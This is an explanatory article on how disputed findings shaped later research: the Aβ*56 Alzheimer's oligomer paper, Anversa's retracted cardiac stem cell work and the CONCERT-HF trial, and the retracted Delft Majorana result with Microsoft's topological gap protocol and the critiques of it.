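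Her group presented its evidence in Liu, Lapcinski and colleagues (2024), *Aβ∗56 is a stable oligomer that impairs memory function in mice*. They used one antibody to pull Aβ out of brain extract and another, which binds the opposite end of the molecule, to detect it on the blot. This makes it much less likely that they were seeing a fragment of the precursor protein. They found a 56-kilodalton band in none of the mice aged 2 to 5 months, 30% of those aged 6 to 11 months, 70% of those aged 12 to 17 months and all of those aged 20 to 25 months. Mice without the human gene did not have the band.

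The group also checked whether their method had created the cluster. Western blots use a detergent that might make single Aβ molecules stick together, so they separated some extracts by size without detergent. In mice that had not yet developed plaques, most of the material other than single molecules still came out at about 55 kilodaltons. They then injected purified Aβ∗56 into the brains of healthy young mice, and the mice's memory got worse.

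These are serious experiments and better evidence for Aβ∗56 than the 2006 paper now is, but they come from the laboratory that made the original claim. Donna Wilcock, an Alzheimer's researcher at Indiana University, called it "an overstatement" to say that the new paper replicated the old one, and Schrag disputed its conclusions in detail. The results also make other laboratories' failures to find Aβ∗56 harder to explain. In 2022 Ashe suggested that Aβ∗56 might be elusive because it is only partly stable, but the new paper describes it as unusually stable.

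*Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß∗56 is associated with Alzheimer's dementia independently of amyloid pathology* (Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe, 2025) has since extended the claim to human brain tissue. Most skeptics probably won't change their minds until an independent laboratory finds the cluster in the same strain of mice and repeats the injections.

### Did the paper steer the field?

Piller described the 2006 paper as support for a key element of the amyloid hypothesis. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford University, told him that the obvious damage was wasted NIH money and wasted thinking, because other scientists used the results as a starting point for their experiments. Wilcock said the paper had led many researchers to look for heavier oligomers. Piller also noted that annual NIH support for studies labeled "amyloid, oligomer, and Alzheimer's" rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million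 in 2021.

The funding figure is weak evidence that the paper caused the increase. NIH spending on Alzheimer's research as a whole grew very quickly in recent years, and interest in oligomers did not begin with Aβ∗56. The three scientists who proposed in 1998 that oligomers cause the disease's brain damage count more than 5,000 articles on the subject since then. (They also founded a company that is developing an antibody against oligomers.)

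In *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, published in *Science*, Selkoe and Cummings (2022) replied that the Aβ∗56 paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the amyloid hypothesis. They said researchers had established by 2008 that its findings could not be replicated. About 16% of Alzheimer's drugs in development were based on the amyloid hypothesis, and none specifically targeted Aβ∗56.

Both authors had financial ties to companies that stood to lose if confidence in amyloid collapsed. Selkoe was a director of and consultant to Prothena Biosciences, and advised Eisai, one of the companies behind the anti-amyloid antibody lecanemab. Jeffrey Cummings, a dementia researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, had consulted for about 30 companies, including Biogen, Eisai, Lilly and Prothena. Selkoe had also cited the 2006 paper at least 13 times.

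The claim that laboratories had given up on Aβ*56 by 2008 is too strong. A few had, but the published failures mostly concerned human samples, and some reviewers and authors continued to treat Aβ*56 as real for another decade.

The claim about drugs holds up much better. The work behind lecanemab began with a mutation that Lars Lannfelt and his colleagues found in a Swedish family and described in 2001, five years before the Minnesota paper. The mutation makes Aβ more likely to form large soluble clusters called protofibrils, and Lannfelt's laboratory at Uppsala University developed an antibody against them. Lannfelt recalled finding the 2006 paper's focus on a single toxic cluster highly implausible. Ashe says the discovery of Aβ∗56 helped spark the research that led to lecanemab, but that is hard to reconcile with Lannfelt's account. Her group's 2024 paper lists Aβ∗56 separately from the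 protofibrils that lecanemab binds.

Selkoe and Cummings are also right that the amyloid hypothesis has other support. Most of the genetic evidence has nothing to do with Aβ∗56, and some of it is much older. This does not mean the hypothesis is correct. Yassine (*Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, 2026) writes that anti-amyloid drugs have had only limited benefits, and asks whether researchers moved too quickly from rare inherited cases to the much more common late-onset form. Scientists would face that question whether or not Aβ∗56 existed.

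Many of the researchers who commented on Alzforum agreed that the paper had made little difference. Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen thought the field would have developed the same way without it. Several commenters worked on oligomers or had ties to drug companies, so they were not neutral. But Schrag, who had no such reason to defend the field, also thought the wider case for oligomers might survive. He attributed the lack of a cure to the complexity of the disease rather than to misconduct, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

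Beth Stutzmann of Rosalind Franklin University raised a different concern, that false support for the leading theory makes it harder to get money for alternatives. Such an effect is plausible but would be difficult to measure, because a rejected grant application leads to no papers or citations.

### From citations to dependent work

Ni and Hutchins tried to estimate the 2006 paper's relative influence by collecting 112,720 publications on Alzheimer's disease. The roughly 2,300 articles that Piller said had cited the paper equaled 2% of that total.

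This percentage depends heavily on the denominator. The collection includes papers from long before 2006, which could not have cited Aβ*56. It also covers all Alzheimer's research, while the paper mattered most to people who study oligomers. If all 2,300 citations came from the roughly 5,000 articles on oligomers, the share would be 46%. The true share for those articles must be lower, because some of the citations came from elsewhere, but it is probably well above 2%.

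A researcher can also mislead a field through more than one paper, so Ni and Hutchins calculated the citation reach of individual authors. They looked at 22,941 people who had been first or last author on at least two Alzheimer's papers:

| Authors | Share of Alzheimer's papers that cite them |
|---|---|
| Average author | 0.3% |
| Average of the 150 authors with the greatest reach | 7.8% |
| Most highly cited author | about 21% |

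Nobody came close to a majority. Lesné's reach was about 2%.

These percentages are upper bounds, since they assume that all of an author's cited papers are false and that every citing paper relies on them. Ni and Hutchins did not sort citations by purpose, but they checked when authors added them. Of 5,250 citations in papers first posted as preprints, 84% were already in the preprint. Earlier research suggests that authors consider these citations more important than those they add after peer review. But preprints can include background references too, so this does not show that 84% of the citations mattered to the results.

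The percentages also leave out indirect dependence. Ni and Hutchins found that in 65% of cases, authors who cited a recent paper also cited at least one of the earlier papers behind it, and concluded that indirect citations are unlikely to spread much false information. That seems too optimistic, since in the other 35% of cases, authors cited none of the earlier papers and could have repeated a false premise without noticing it.

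According to Cure Alzheimer's Fund, researchers have widely cited the 2006 paper as general support for the idea that oligomers matter in Alzheimer's disease. Some of them also had other evidence. *Alzheimer's disease*, a 2009 review, accepted the rat experiment as proof that a soluble form of Aβ can disrupt memory, but also described evidence for smaller clusters and argued that Aβ∗56 was unlikely to be the only harmful one.

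The conclusions most at risk are in papers about Aβ*56 itself, most of which came from Lesné and Ashe. A journal has already retracted a later paper by Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, including Lesné and Ashe, because one of its figures duplicated an image from the 2006 paper.

The handful of studies by other groups need closer reading. In one, researchers gave mice an antibody against tau, another protein involved in Alzheimer's. The animals' memory improved and their Aβ∗56 fell by about 60%, even though their plaques increased. If Aβ∗56 is an artifact, the memory improvement is still real, but the researchers lose one possible explanation for it.

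## How did disputed heart stem cell results lead to trials in patients?

Doctors tested heart stem cells on patients, whereas none of the Alzheimer's drugs in development targeted Aβ∗56. In 2001 a group led by Piero Anversa, then at New York Medical College, reported that stem cells from bone marrow could regrow heart muscle in mice after a heart attack. The group later reported that the heart has stem cells of its own. Other laboratories could not reproduce the marrow result, and genetic experiments published from 2014 on indicated that the supposed heart stem cells almost never become heart muscle. In October 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where Anversa had worked from 2007 to 2015, said journals should retract 31 papers from his laboratories.

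### What Anversa's group claimed

During a heart attack, part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply and dies. The scar that replaces it cannot contract, so many survivors develop heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Cardiologists had long believed that an adult heart could not grow new muscle.

The cells in Anversa's experiments carry c-kit, a protein on the surface of blood-forming stem cells and several other cell types. Anversa presented the marrow results at an American Heart Association meeting in 2000 and published them in *Nature* the next year. "It was like he grew the heart back," recalled Charles Murry, a stem cell researcher at the University of Washington, in *He Promised to Restore Damaged Hearts. Harvard Says It Was Scientific Malpractice*, a 2018 New York Times article reprinted by WRAL.

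In 2003 the group described c-kit cells in the hearts of adult rats. The cells could reportedly copy themselves and turn into heart muscle or blood vessels, and they produced substantial new muscle when the researchers injected them into damaged hearts. Nobody had expected the heart to contain stem cells. The finding also suggested a treatment in which doctors would take c-kit cells from a patient's heart, grow more in a dish and inject them back.

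### The failed replications of 2004

Murry and Loren Field of Indiana University had tried to turn marrow cells into heart muscle in the late 1990s. They saw no new heart cells and moved on without publishing. After hearing Anversa speak in 2000, they tried again. They still found no new heart cells, and published the result in *Haematopoietic stem cells do not transdifferentiate into cardiac myocytes in myocardial infarcts* (2004).

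Balsam, Wagers and colleagues (2004), in *Haematopoietic stem cells adopt mature haematopoietic fates in ischaemic myocardium*, injected damaged hearts with marrow cells from mice engineered to make a green fluorescent protein, so that they could find the cells later. The cells had developed into ordinary blood cells. A third group, which included Bernd Fleischmann of the University of Bonn, found a few heart muscle cells carrying the marrow cells' marker, but these lay outside the damaged area and had formed when marrow cells fused with existing muscle cells.

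At one meeting, Murry showed a picture of heart cells from his own laboratory next to one from Anversa's. He then showed an altered version of his own picture that looked just like Anversa's. Bernardo Nadal-Ginard, one of Anversa's collaborators, replied from the audience that he loved Plácido Domingo and had tried to sing like him, but always failed. "You," he told Murry, "are not Plácido Domingo." Other scientists later called this the virtuoso defense. A lack of skill can explain a failed replication, but in his reply Nadal-Ginard did not identify anything Murry had done wrong.

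Researchers kept pursuing the idea for two reasons. Some laboratories reported a few new heart cells, though far fewer than Anversa had described, and Field thinks these results kept people hopeful. The failed replications also tested only marrow cells, so researchers could accept that marrow cells do not make heart muscle and still believe in the heart's own stem cells. Many then turned to those cells. The same group had made the claims about both kinds of cell, so the failures were a reason to check the second claim carefully before building on it.

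### The first trials

Companies began injecting marrow cells into people's hearts soon after the 2001 paper, according to Murry. In 2007 Harvard made Anversa a professor and the Brigham put him in charge of its Center for Regenerative Medicine. The hospital later said that controversy over someone's findings was not enough to rule out a qualified candidate. "For ten years, he ran everything," Jeffery Molkentin of Cincinnati Children's Hospital told STAT and Retraction Watch.

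SCIPIO was an early trial of c-kit cells from patients' own hearts. As a phase 1 trial, it was mainly meant to check that the treatment was safe. The patients had weak hearts after a heart attack, and Anversa's laboratory prepared the cells. The encouraging results, published in *The Lancet* in 2011, showed smaller scars and a higher ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. *The Lancet* later retracted the paper because of doubts about the laboratory's work, according to *Unlocking the Pragmatic Potential of Regenerative Therapies in Heart Failure with Next-Generation*. Without reliable records of how the laboratory made the cells, nobody can be sure what the patients received.

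The first public sign of false data came from a different study. Jan Kajstura, a senior member of Anversa's team, was first author on a 2012 paper that estimated the age of heart cells from their radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests in the 1950s had raised the amount of this carbon in the environment, and the amount in a cell depends partly on when the cell formed. If the heart never made new cells, the levels should have differed between older and younger people. The paper reported no such difference among 36 hearts from people aged 2 to 78, and concluded that the heart constantly replaces its cells.

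Bruce Buchholz of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had measured the carbon, and was stunned to see that someone had changed his numbers to make the old hearts look like the young ones. He called Anversa and demanded a retraction. Anversa said he had not known about any changes. Kajstura redid the analysis, and Anversa was satisfied that the conclusion was still right, but the journal *Circulation* retracted the paper in 2014. Buchholz caught the problem because he had his own copy of the data, which most readers of a paper don't have.

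### Following the cells in mice

Genetic lineage tracing is a better way to test the heart stem cell claim, because it shows what a type of cell turns into inside the animal. Researchers breed mice with two additions to their DNA. The first sits in the gene for c-kit and makes any cell that uses this gene also produce an enzyme called Cre. The second is a gene for a green fluorescent protein, kept off by a "stop" sequence in front of it. Cre cuts out the stop sequence, so the cell turns green. The cut is permanent, and all the cell's descendants inherit it. If c-kit cells make heart muscle, some heart muscle cells should therefore be green. In one version, Cre works only while the mice receive the drug tamoxifen, so researchers can choose when to label the cells.

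van Berlo, Kanisicak and colleagues (2014), in *c-kit+ Cells Minimally Contribute Cardiomyocytes to the Heart*, a study from Molkentin's laboratory, took hearts apart and counted the green muscle cells:

| Mice | Muscle cells counted | Green cells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling from before birth | 303,264 | 81 | 0.027% |
| Labeling in adulthood | 127,284 | 7 | 0.0055% |
| Labeling in adulthood, with a heart attack | 225,760 | 37 | 0.016% |

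Even these figures may be too high, because some of the muscle cells counted may have formed by fusion. To check, the researchers used mice whose cells start out red and turn green when Cre acts. A muscle cell that grew from a c-kit cell should be only green, while one that formed by fusion should be both colors. Between 80% and 88% of the green muscle cells were also red, so the true share was probably about a fifth of the measured one. c-kit cells did produce large numbers of endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The researchers concluded that c-kit cells can make heart muscle, but far too little to affect how well the heart works.

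Sultana, Zhang and colleagues used a different set of mice in *Resident c-kit+ cells in the heart are not cardiac stem cells* (2015) and reached an even more negative conclusion. They found that c-kit cells in the mouse heart are already endothelial cells, and make up about 43% of the endothelial cells in the main chambers. Descendants of c-kit cells made up less than 0.04% of heart muscle. After a heart attack, the researchers found fewer than 20 muscle cells descended from c-kit cells in the injured part of each heart and about 30 in the uninjured part, so the injury did not seem to prompt any repair.

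### Did the tracing miss the stem cells?

The strongest objection came from Nadal-Ginard and his colleagues, who argued that the method could not detect the true stem cells because they are rare and make very little c-kit. They would therefore make very little Cre and often fail to turn green. Vicinanza, Aquila and colleagues (2018), in *Kitcre knock-in mice fail to fate-map cardiac stem cells*, tested this in the same kinds of mice. After two weeks of tamoxifen, about 80% of mast cells, which are immune cells with a lot of c-kit, had turned green. In the group of heart cells that should contain the stem cells, 1% or fewer had turned green, rising to 10% at most after four months of tamoxifen.

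They also pointed out that inserting Cre disables one of a mouse's two copies of the c-kit gene. Stem cells from these mice grew poorly and rarely turned into muscle, but recovered when the researchers restored the gene. When the group injected stem cells from mice with both copies intact into damaged hearts, about 3.5% of the muscle cells at the edge of the damage came from the injected cells. Finally, the red protein breaks down slowly in heart muscle, so a cell can be both red and green without having formed by fusion.

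This criticism is partly fair, since lineage tracing can only follow cells that it labels. But correcting for poor labeling alone is unlikely to make the results support the original claim. If the method labeled only one stem cell in ten, the 0.027% that van Berlo and colleagues found would become about 0.27%, or fewer than three muscle cells in a thousand. The argument that the mice have damaged stem cells is harder to answer this way. Sultana and colleagues had partly addressed it by using an antibody to look for c-kit in normal mice, and again often found it on endothelial cells. The evidence that healthy c-kit cells do make muscle came once more from researchers who had long defended the claim.

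Most of the field sided with the tracing studies. In December 2014, van Berlo and Molkentin questioned whether the heart has a biologically important population of stem cells in *An emerging consensus on cardiac regeneration*. A more recent review, *Cardiac stem cells as a source of myocardial regeneration*, leaves open the possibility that a few cells able to make muscle are hidden among the others, which is a much smaller claim than the one that led to trials.

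### Why did a new trial begin in 2015?

In 2015, a year after the tracing results, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) began CONCERT-HF, a $7.9 million trial of c-kit cells. NHLBI officials no longer expected the cells to turn into heart muscle, but they and other researchers thought the cells might help in another way.

The argument is that injected cells release chemical signals that may reduce inflammation and scarring, keep damaged cells alive and encourage new blood vessels. *Basic and Translational Research in Cardiac Repair and Regeneration*, a review in a leading cardiology journal, counts at least 50 studies by 26 independent groups in which c-kit cells improved heart function in animals. Most of that evidence does not depend on Anversa's data. According to The Scientist, Molkentin also thought that c-kit cells grown in a dish and injected in large numbers might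 behave differently from those already in the heart.

This is a reasonable case for studying cell therapy, but a weak one for using c-kit cells in particular. The same review accepts that these cells do not become heart muscle and that they act much like most other types of cell. Researchers chose them because they were supposed to be the heart's own stem cells. Without that claim, there is little reason to prefer them to cells that are easier to obtain.

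CONCERT-HF did compare them with another type. It was a double-blind trial, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The 125 patients had heart failure caused by poor blood supply, and an average ejection fraction of about 29%, roughly half the normal value. Doctors injected one of four treatments into the wall of the heart:

- 5 million c-kit cells from the patient's own heart
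- 150 million mesenchymal cells, a different type of cell, from the patient's bone marrow
- both types of cell
- a placebo

The NHLBI paused the trial in October 2018, after the news about the 31 papers. David Goff, who directed its cardiovascular division, said that none of the disputed papers specifically related to the trial, KQED reported. But Denis Buxton, the division's associate director, called Anversa's work a "catalyst" for it. The work helped motivate the trial, but the trial's results don't seem to depend on it, because a randomized comparison can show whether a treatment helps even if the theory behind it is wrong. Still, the patients who agreed to heart injections were taking a risk that the false papers had helped to justify.

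The trial was later completed, and the treatments appeared safe. But none of them clearly improved ejection fraction, the size of the heart's main chamber or the size of the scar. After six months, ejection fraction with c-kit cells alone differed from placebo by only about 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, according to *Regenerating Damaged Myocardium*.

Two other results were more positive. Major cardiac events, such as a hospital stay for heart failure, affected 28% of the placebo group but 6.5% of the patients who received c-kit cells. Patients who received mesenchymal cells, with or without c-kit cells, reported a better quality of life. The review *Cardiac Reverse Remodeling in Ischemic Heart Disease with Novel Therapies for Heart* calls CONCERT-HF a landmark trial that provided strong evidence.

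That claim is too strong. With about 31 patients in each group, the percentages mean that roughly nine people had cardiac events in one group and two in the other, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). The researchers compared three treatments with placebo on many measures, so one result of that strength could well have arisen by chance. *Cardiac regeneration following myocardial infarction* adds that the groups differed significantly only when the researchers combined several kinds of event.

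The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that c-kit cells rebuild the heart, since more muscle should have led to stronger pumping or a smaller scar. It doesn't rule out a benefit from the signals the cells release. A larger trial could test whether the drop in cardiac events is real, but it would also have to show that c-kit cells do something other cells can't.

### The settlement and the retractions

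The Brigham itself reported its concerns about Anversa's laboratory to the government. In April 2017 the hospital and its parent company, Partners HealthCare, agreed to pay $10 million to settle allegations that the laboratory had fraudulently obtained NIH grants. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged in *Partners Healthcare and Brigham and Women’s Hospital Agree to Pay $10 Million* that Anversa, Kajstura and a third researcher, Annarosa Leri, knew or should have known that their grant applications contained false information. It listed problems including fabricated data and images and "invalid and inaccurately characterized cardiac stem cells", but the settlement was not a court finding of guilt.

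Harvard and the Brigham told Anversa in October 2018 that he had committed misconduct in eight papers, some of them unpublished, and in a grant application. They did not find enough evidence to hold him responsible for the problems in the other papers, and their letter did not name anyone else. Anversa denies wrongdoing and blames Kajstura, who did not respond to the New York Times' requests for comment. Lawyers for Anversa and Leri said the two had never altered data and stood by their findings, including the existence of heart stem cells.

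Retractions came slowly. By mid-December 2018, journals had retracted 14 of Anversa's papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Anversa cardiac stem cell lab earns 13 retractions* (2018). Two American Heart Association journals retracted 12 of those in a single day. *The Lancet* has since also retracted its SCIPIO paper. Harvard and the Brigham did not list the 31 papers when they announced their recommendation, which made it hard for other researchers to tell which results to stop using.

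### How much money went into the idea?

The NIH has spent at least $588 million since 2001 on research into whether adult stem cells can regenerate or heal damaged hearts, according to Reuters' *The Anversa lab's legacy*. It spent more than $249 million of this after March 2013, when the government already knew of allegations that Anversa's laboratory had fabricated research.

These figures do not measure the cost of the false papers, because they cover research on adult stem cells and the heart in general, including work on other types of cell and by groups with no connection to Anversa. Some of that research would have gone ahead anyway, and some produced useful results. Anversa's own federal grants came to tens of millions of dollars, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Nobody has worked out, grant by grant, how much, if any, of the rest of the $588 million other researchers spent because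 they believed his results. The total also leaves out money from companies, charities and other governments.

Spending after 2013 is harder to defend than earlier spending, but the allegations concerned one laboratory and did not show that every kind of cell therapy was useless. A better test of the later spending is how much of it went to projects that still assumed c-kit cells could become heart muscle. Reuters found that, as of 2022, no scientist had credibly shown that adult stem cells regenerate the human heart. Many researchers have since turned to growing heart muscle from pluripotent stem cells, which can become any cell type in the body, or to making the heart's existing muscle cells divide.

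## Why did the search for Majorana qubits outlast its retracted evidence?

The search for Majorana qubits, like the heart cell trials, outlasted its best-known evidence, mainly because the theory and the investment were older than that evidence and did not depend on it. In 2018 a group led by Leo Kouwenhoven at Delft University of Technology reported an electrical signal that seemed to show Majorana zero modes, unusual electron states that Microsoft hopes to use in quantum computers. The group retracted the paper in 2021 because the full data did not support it. Microsoft has since announced two chips based on the same idea, and physicists still disagree about whether either contains a Majorana mode.

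### What is a Majorana zero mode?

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Small disturbances destroy the combination, so most designers plan to encode each reliable qubit in many unreliable ones and keep correcting the errors. Microsoft wanted a qubit that was less prone to errors.

Majorana modes are named after Ettore Majorana, an Italian physicist who suggested in 1937 that some particles might be their own antiparticles. The modes are collective states of many electrons rather than free particles. Theory predicts one at each end of a thin semiconductor wire coated with a superconductor, if the wire is clean enough and the magnetic field is right. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and breaking a pair takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the gap. Together, the two end modes can hold one unpaired electron without adding energy,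 which is why they are called "zero" modes. The wire can therefore hold an even or an odd number of electrons at the same energy. Whether that number is even or odd is the wire's parity, which stores the information.

The parity belongs to both ends together, so a disturbance at one end should not change it. Physics World compares this to a twist in a buckled belt, which nobody can smooth out without undoing the buckle. The protection fails if the two modes are close enough to overlap. It also fails if the wire has no gap, because stray electrons can then enter and change the parity.

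### Why physicists looked for 2e²/h

To look for a Majorana mode, physicists attach an electrode to one end of the wire through a thin barrier and measure the conductance, which is the current divided by the voltage. At voltages too low to break a pair, an electron can enter the superconductor only by pairing with a second electron from the electrode. If the electrons travel through a single channel, the conductance is G = (2e²/h) × A, where e is the electron's charge, h is Planck's constant and A is the probability that an arriving electron pairs up.

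At an ordinary barrier, A is small and depends on the barrier. At a Majorana mode, theory predicts that A is exactly 1 at zero voltage, whatever the barrier. Conductance should therefore peak at zero voltage, with a height of 2e²/h, about 77 microsiemens. The height should stay the same while the experimenter changes the barrier or the magnetic field, which would produce a plateau. *Experimental review on Majorana zero-modes in hybrid nanowires* (2020) describes a plateau that does not depend on the barrier as substantial evidence for Majorana modes, but accepts that the link is ambiguous in real experiments.

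One reason is that defects near the end of a wire can trap electrons in ordinary states, known as Andreev bound states, that have almost zero energy. The conductance peak from such a state can have any height from zero to 4e²/h. An experimenter who keeps adjusting the voltages will sometimes find a peak close to 2e²/h, the value predicted for a Majorana state, and it may even stay there through some further adjustment. A real Majorana peak may not match the predicted value exactly, because heat and the limited length of the wire both disturb it. Researchers therefore have to accept a near match, which makes it easier to mistake an ordinary state for a Majorana state.

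*Non-Majorana states yield nearly quantized conductance in superconductor-semiconductor nanowire devices* (Yu et al., 2020) showed that conductance peaks can closely resemble a Majorana signature by coincidence. At the left end of a nanowire, the team found peaks close to 2e²/h that responded to the barrier and to the strength and direction of the magnetic field much as Majorana peaks should. Under the same conditions, they saw dips at the other end. Majorana modes come in pairs, so a well-separated pair should have produced a peak at both ends, and measuring only the left end would not have revealed the mismatch.

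### The 2018 plateau and the missing data

Kouwenhoven's group first reported peaks at zero voltage in 2012 and cautiously called them "signatures" of Majorana modes. Other laboratories widely reproduced the result, according to *Timeline retracted Majorana papers*, an account by QuTech, the Delft institute where the group worked. But reproducing a peak does not show what causes it. The 2018 *Nature* paper seemed to identify the cause. The group reported that in indium antimonide wires coated with aluminum, the peak rose to 2e²/h and stayed there as they varied the magnetic field and the barrier.

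Two former members of the group, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained some of the underlying data and found that the published figures did not match it. Both had co-authored the 2012 paper and also worked on the study by Yu and colleagues. After they told the authors, *Nature* published an expression of concern in 2020 and the university began an investigation.

*Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* (Ivezic, 2026) recounts that the researchers had altered some of the data with corrections their paper did not mention, and that a recalibration shifted the key values by 8%. An error of that size mattered because the paper claimed that the conductance settled at an exact predicted value, 2e²/h. When the researchers plotted all their measurements, some points fell outside the margin of error around that value, and the conductance had passed through it without settling there.

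A panel of outside experts concluded that all the data seemed to come from genuine measurements. But the authors had selected data that supported the phenomenon they were looking for and left out data that could have raised questions. The panel saw no evidence that they had done this intentionally. The authors retracted the paper on March 8, 2021, the day the panel's report came out, and apologized for "insufficient scientific rigour".

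The university did not issue its own ruling until June 2022, when it found that Kouwenhoven and the first author, Hao Zhang, had been partly negligent and partly culpably negligent, but had not violated scientific integrity. The ruling fits the panel's view that the authors had misled themselves as well as their readers, though an outsider may find it hard to see how culpable negligence with data does not violate scientific integrity.

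Some of the same researchers had to retract a second paper, *Epitaxy of advanced nanowire quantum devices*, which *Nature* had published in 2017. Its authors posted the raw data and a description of several problems in March 2021, and the retraction followed in April 2022. The university cleared Kouwenhoven in that case and found another person negligent.

QuTech then compared figures with raw data in several more Majorana papers and found errors in a few. One needed a correction, after the journal's editors had consulted outside experts, but QuTech says the errors did not affect that paper's conclusions. The institute was checking its own work, but it also posted the data for others to check. The extended data for the 2018 paper appeared only in June 2024. Journal editors have also attached warnings to two other Microsoft-backed papers, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, according to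 GDN Online.

### Did the program rest on the finding?

Microsoft had been pursuing Majorana qubits for years before the 2018 paper. ChannelNews' *Questions Raised Over Microsoft Quantum Computing Claims* reports that the company has worked on them for nearly two decades, so the effort also predates the 2012 experiment. The theory is older than both papers. Sankar Das Sarma and other theorists had worked out that Majorana modes should appear in the kind of wires used in these experiments, and a failure to find them could just mean that the wires were too dirty.

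The 2018 result mattered because it suggested that real wires were already clean enough. When it was retracted, physicists lost their best reason to think so, and any paper that relied on the plateau as proof lost that support, but the prediction itself still stood. Cardiologists who used c-kit cells were in a worse position, because they had chosen those cells based on the claim that failed.

The Delft researchers seem to have let the program shape how they interpreted the finding. They knew the exact number that theory predicted, had spent years looking for it, and kept the data that agreed with it. Microsoft was also ready to celebrate before the paper came out. At a company conference in September 2017, Kouwenhoven handed a "Majorana chip" to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said it seemed "like a transistor moment". Microsoft now says that the retracted work took place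 outside its own laboratories and that it did not review the data before publication. If so, it did not check a result that supported one of its largest scientific bets.

It was reasonable to continue after the retraction, since a bad measurement does not refute a sound prediction, but it is hard to know when to stop. Das Sarma has written that the early sightings were hasty, and thinks researchers need to cut disorder by at least another factor of two before they can be confident. Unless researchers say in advance how clean a wire has to be, they can blame any failure on disorder, and no failure will count against the program.

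### The topological gap protocol

Microsoft's answer to the problem of human judgment was the topological gap protocol, an automated test for the state in which Majorana modes should appear. Physicists call this state topological, because its protection comes from the overall structure of the system and not from local details. The test uses measurements from both ends of the wire. Software goes through many combinations of magnetic field and gate voltage and looks for regions that meet two conditions:

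- there is a conductance peak at zero voltage at both ends of the wire
- the gap has closed and then reopened as the field increased, which theory predicts when a wire enters the topological state

The first condition would have ruled out the one-sided peaks that Yu and colleagues found. In 2023 Microsoft reported that several devices made of indium arsenide and aluminum had passed.

Henry Legg, a physicist now at the University of St Andrews, has been the protocol's most persistent critic. Microsoft researchers had reported a simulation in which an ordinary wire failed the test, as it should. Legg, Hess and colleagues responded in *Reply to Antipov et al., Microsoft Quantum* (2023) with a case that passed, which combined ordinary peaks at zero voltage with an ordinary mechanism that makes the gap seem to reopen. Roman Lutchyn of Microsoft has answered that Legg found one misleading case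 out of roughly 700, and that the protocol works when researchers choose its settings sensibly.

A single false positive shows that passing the test doesn't prove a region is topological, but the test can still provide evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how rare the topological state is. If researchers search many regions in many devices and almost none are topological, even a small false-positive rate could account for most of the passes.

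Legg (2025) argued in *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* that the protocol has no consistent definition of "gap" or "topological", and that Microsoft used different parameters for simulations and for real devices. Researchers know the right answer beforehand only in a simulation, so an error rate calculated there is little guide to devices tested in another way. Automation had removed the temptation to pick good data points by hand, but people still chose the measurement range and the thresholds.

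Microsoft rejected the criticism in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025). It said that its conductance data do show a gap, that direct measurements show low disorder, and that a separate parity test would not have worked in a wire without a gap. This last argument became central to its defense in 2026.

### From Majorana 1 to Majorana 2

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it described as the first quantum processor with a topological core. The chip had eight qubits, and Microsoft said the design could grow to a million. In a *Nature* paper published at the same time, the researchers reported only that they could read out in a single measurement whether a state held an even or an odd number of electrons. The journal's editors added a note that the results were not evidence for Majorana zero modes in the devices.

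Besides reading a qubit's parity, researchers must show that they can create and control a combination of the two states, which takes a second kind of measurement. Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's work on quantum hardware, presented data from such a measurement at a physics meeting in March 2025. Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell University said she had wanted the data to "come out screaming at me" that there were only two states, but had not seen that. Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft's new topological quantum chip* reports that Legg spoke to a packed room the day before. He said the protocol could not even detect a gap reliably, according to the American Physical Society.

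On June 2, 2026, Microsoft announced Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminum because lead has a larger superconducting gap. The parity lasted about 20 seconds on average and sometimes up to a minute, about 1,000 times longer than before. Microsoft brought its target for a practical quantum computer forward to 2029, according to Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft’s upgraded Majorana quantum computing chip fizzles with physicists*.

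The longer lifetime is a real hardware improvement, and even critics mostly accept that the devices are getting better. But a longer lifetime is weak evidence for Majorana modes, because an ordinary state can also keep its parity if few stray electrons reach it. The new manuscript again reported parity readout without the second measurement.

### Legg's critique in *Nature*

On June 24, 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed critique by Legg together with a reply from Microsoft. The critique concerns the February 2025 *Nature* paper (University of St Andrews, *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft’s quantum computing claims*, 2026). Scientific American reported that the critique was about a paper published earlier in June, but that month's manuscript on Majorana 2 was a preprint.

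The 2025 paper showed maps of where the device passed the protocol but not the conductance measurements behind them. Legg got those measurements from Microsoft's archived data set. He says they show a disordered wire with no clear gap, as well as signs of quantum dots, small pockets of trapped electrons that could explain Microsoft's measurements without any Majorana modes. He also found that a small shift in the range of measurements could change the protocol's result for the same region from "gapped", the only result the paper included, to "gapless".

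Legg also found two errors in the code. One was in the step that isolates the part of a signal that changes sign when the voltage does, which requires comparing each reading with the one at the opposite voltage. The code paired readings by reversing the list, which works only if the voltages are symmetric around zero. If a list ran from −9 to +11 microvolts, for instance, the code would pair −9 with +11 instead of +9.

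The second error was in the plotting code, which displayed only the largest region that passed. Reviewers of the 2025 paper had asked whether there were other regions. Microsoft told them that it had investigated the only one in the range it explored, but Legg says this was wrong, according to The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Boffin Claims Microsoft's 'Quantum Leap' Is Invalid Due To 'Basic Python Errors'*. After he corrected both errors, the magnetic field Microsoft used for its main measurement fell in a secondary region.

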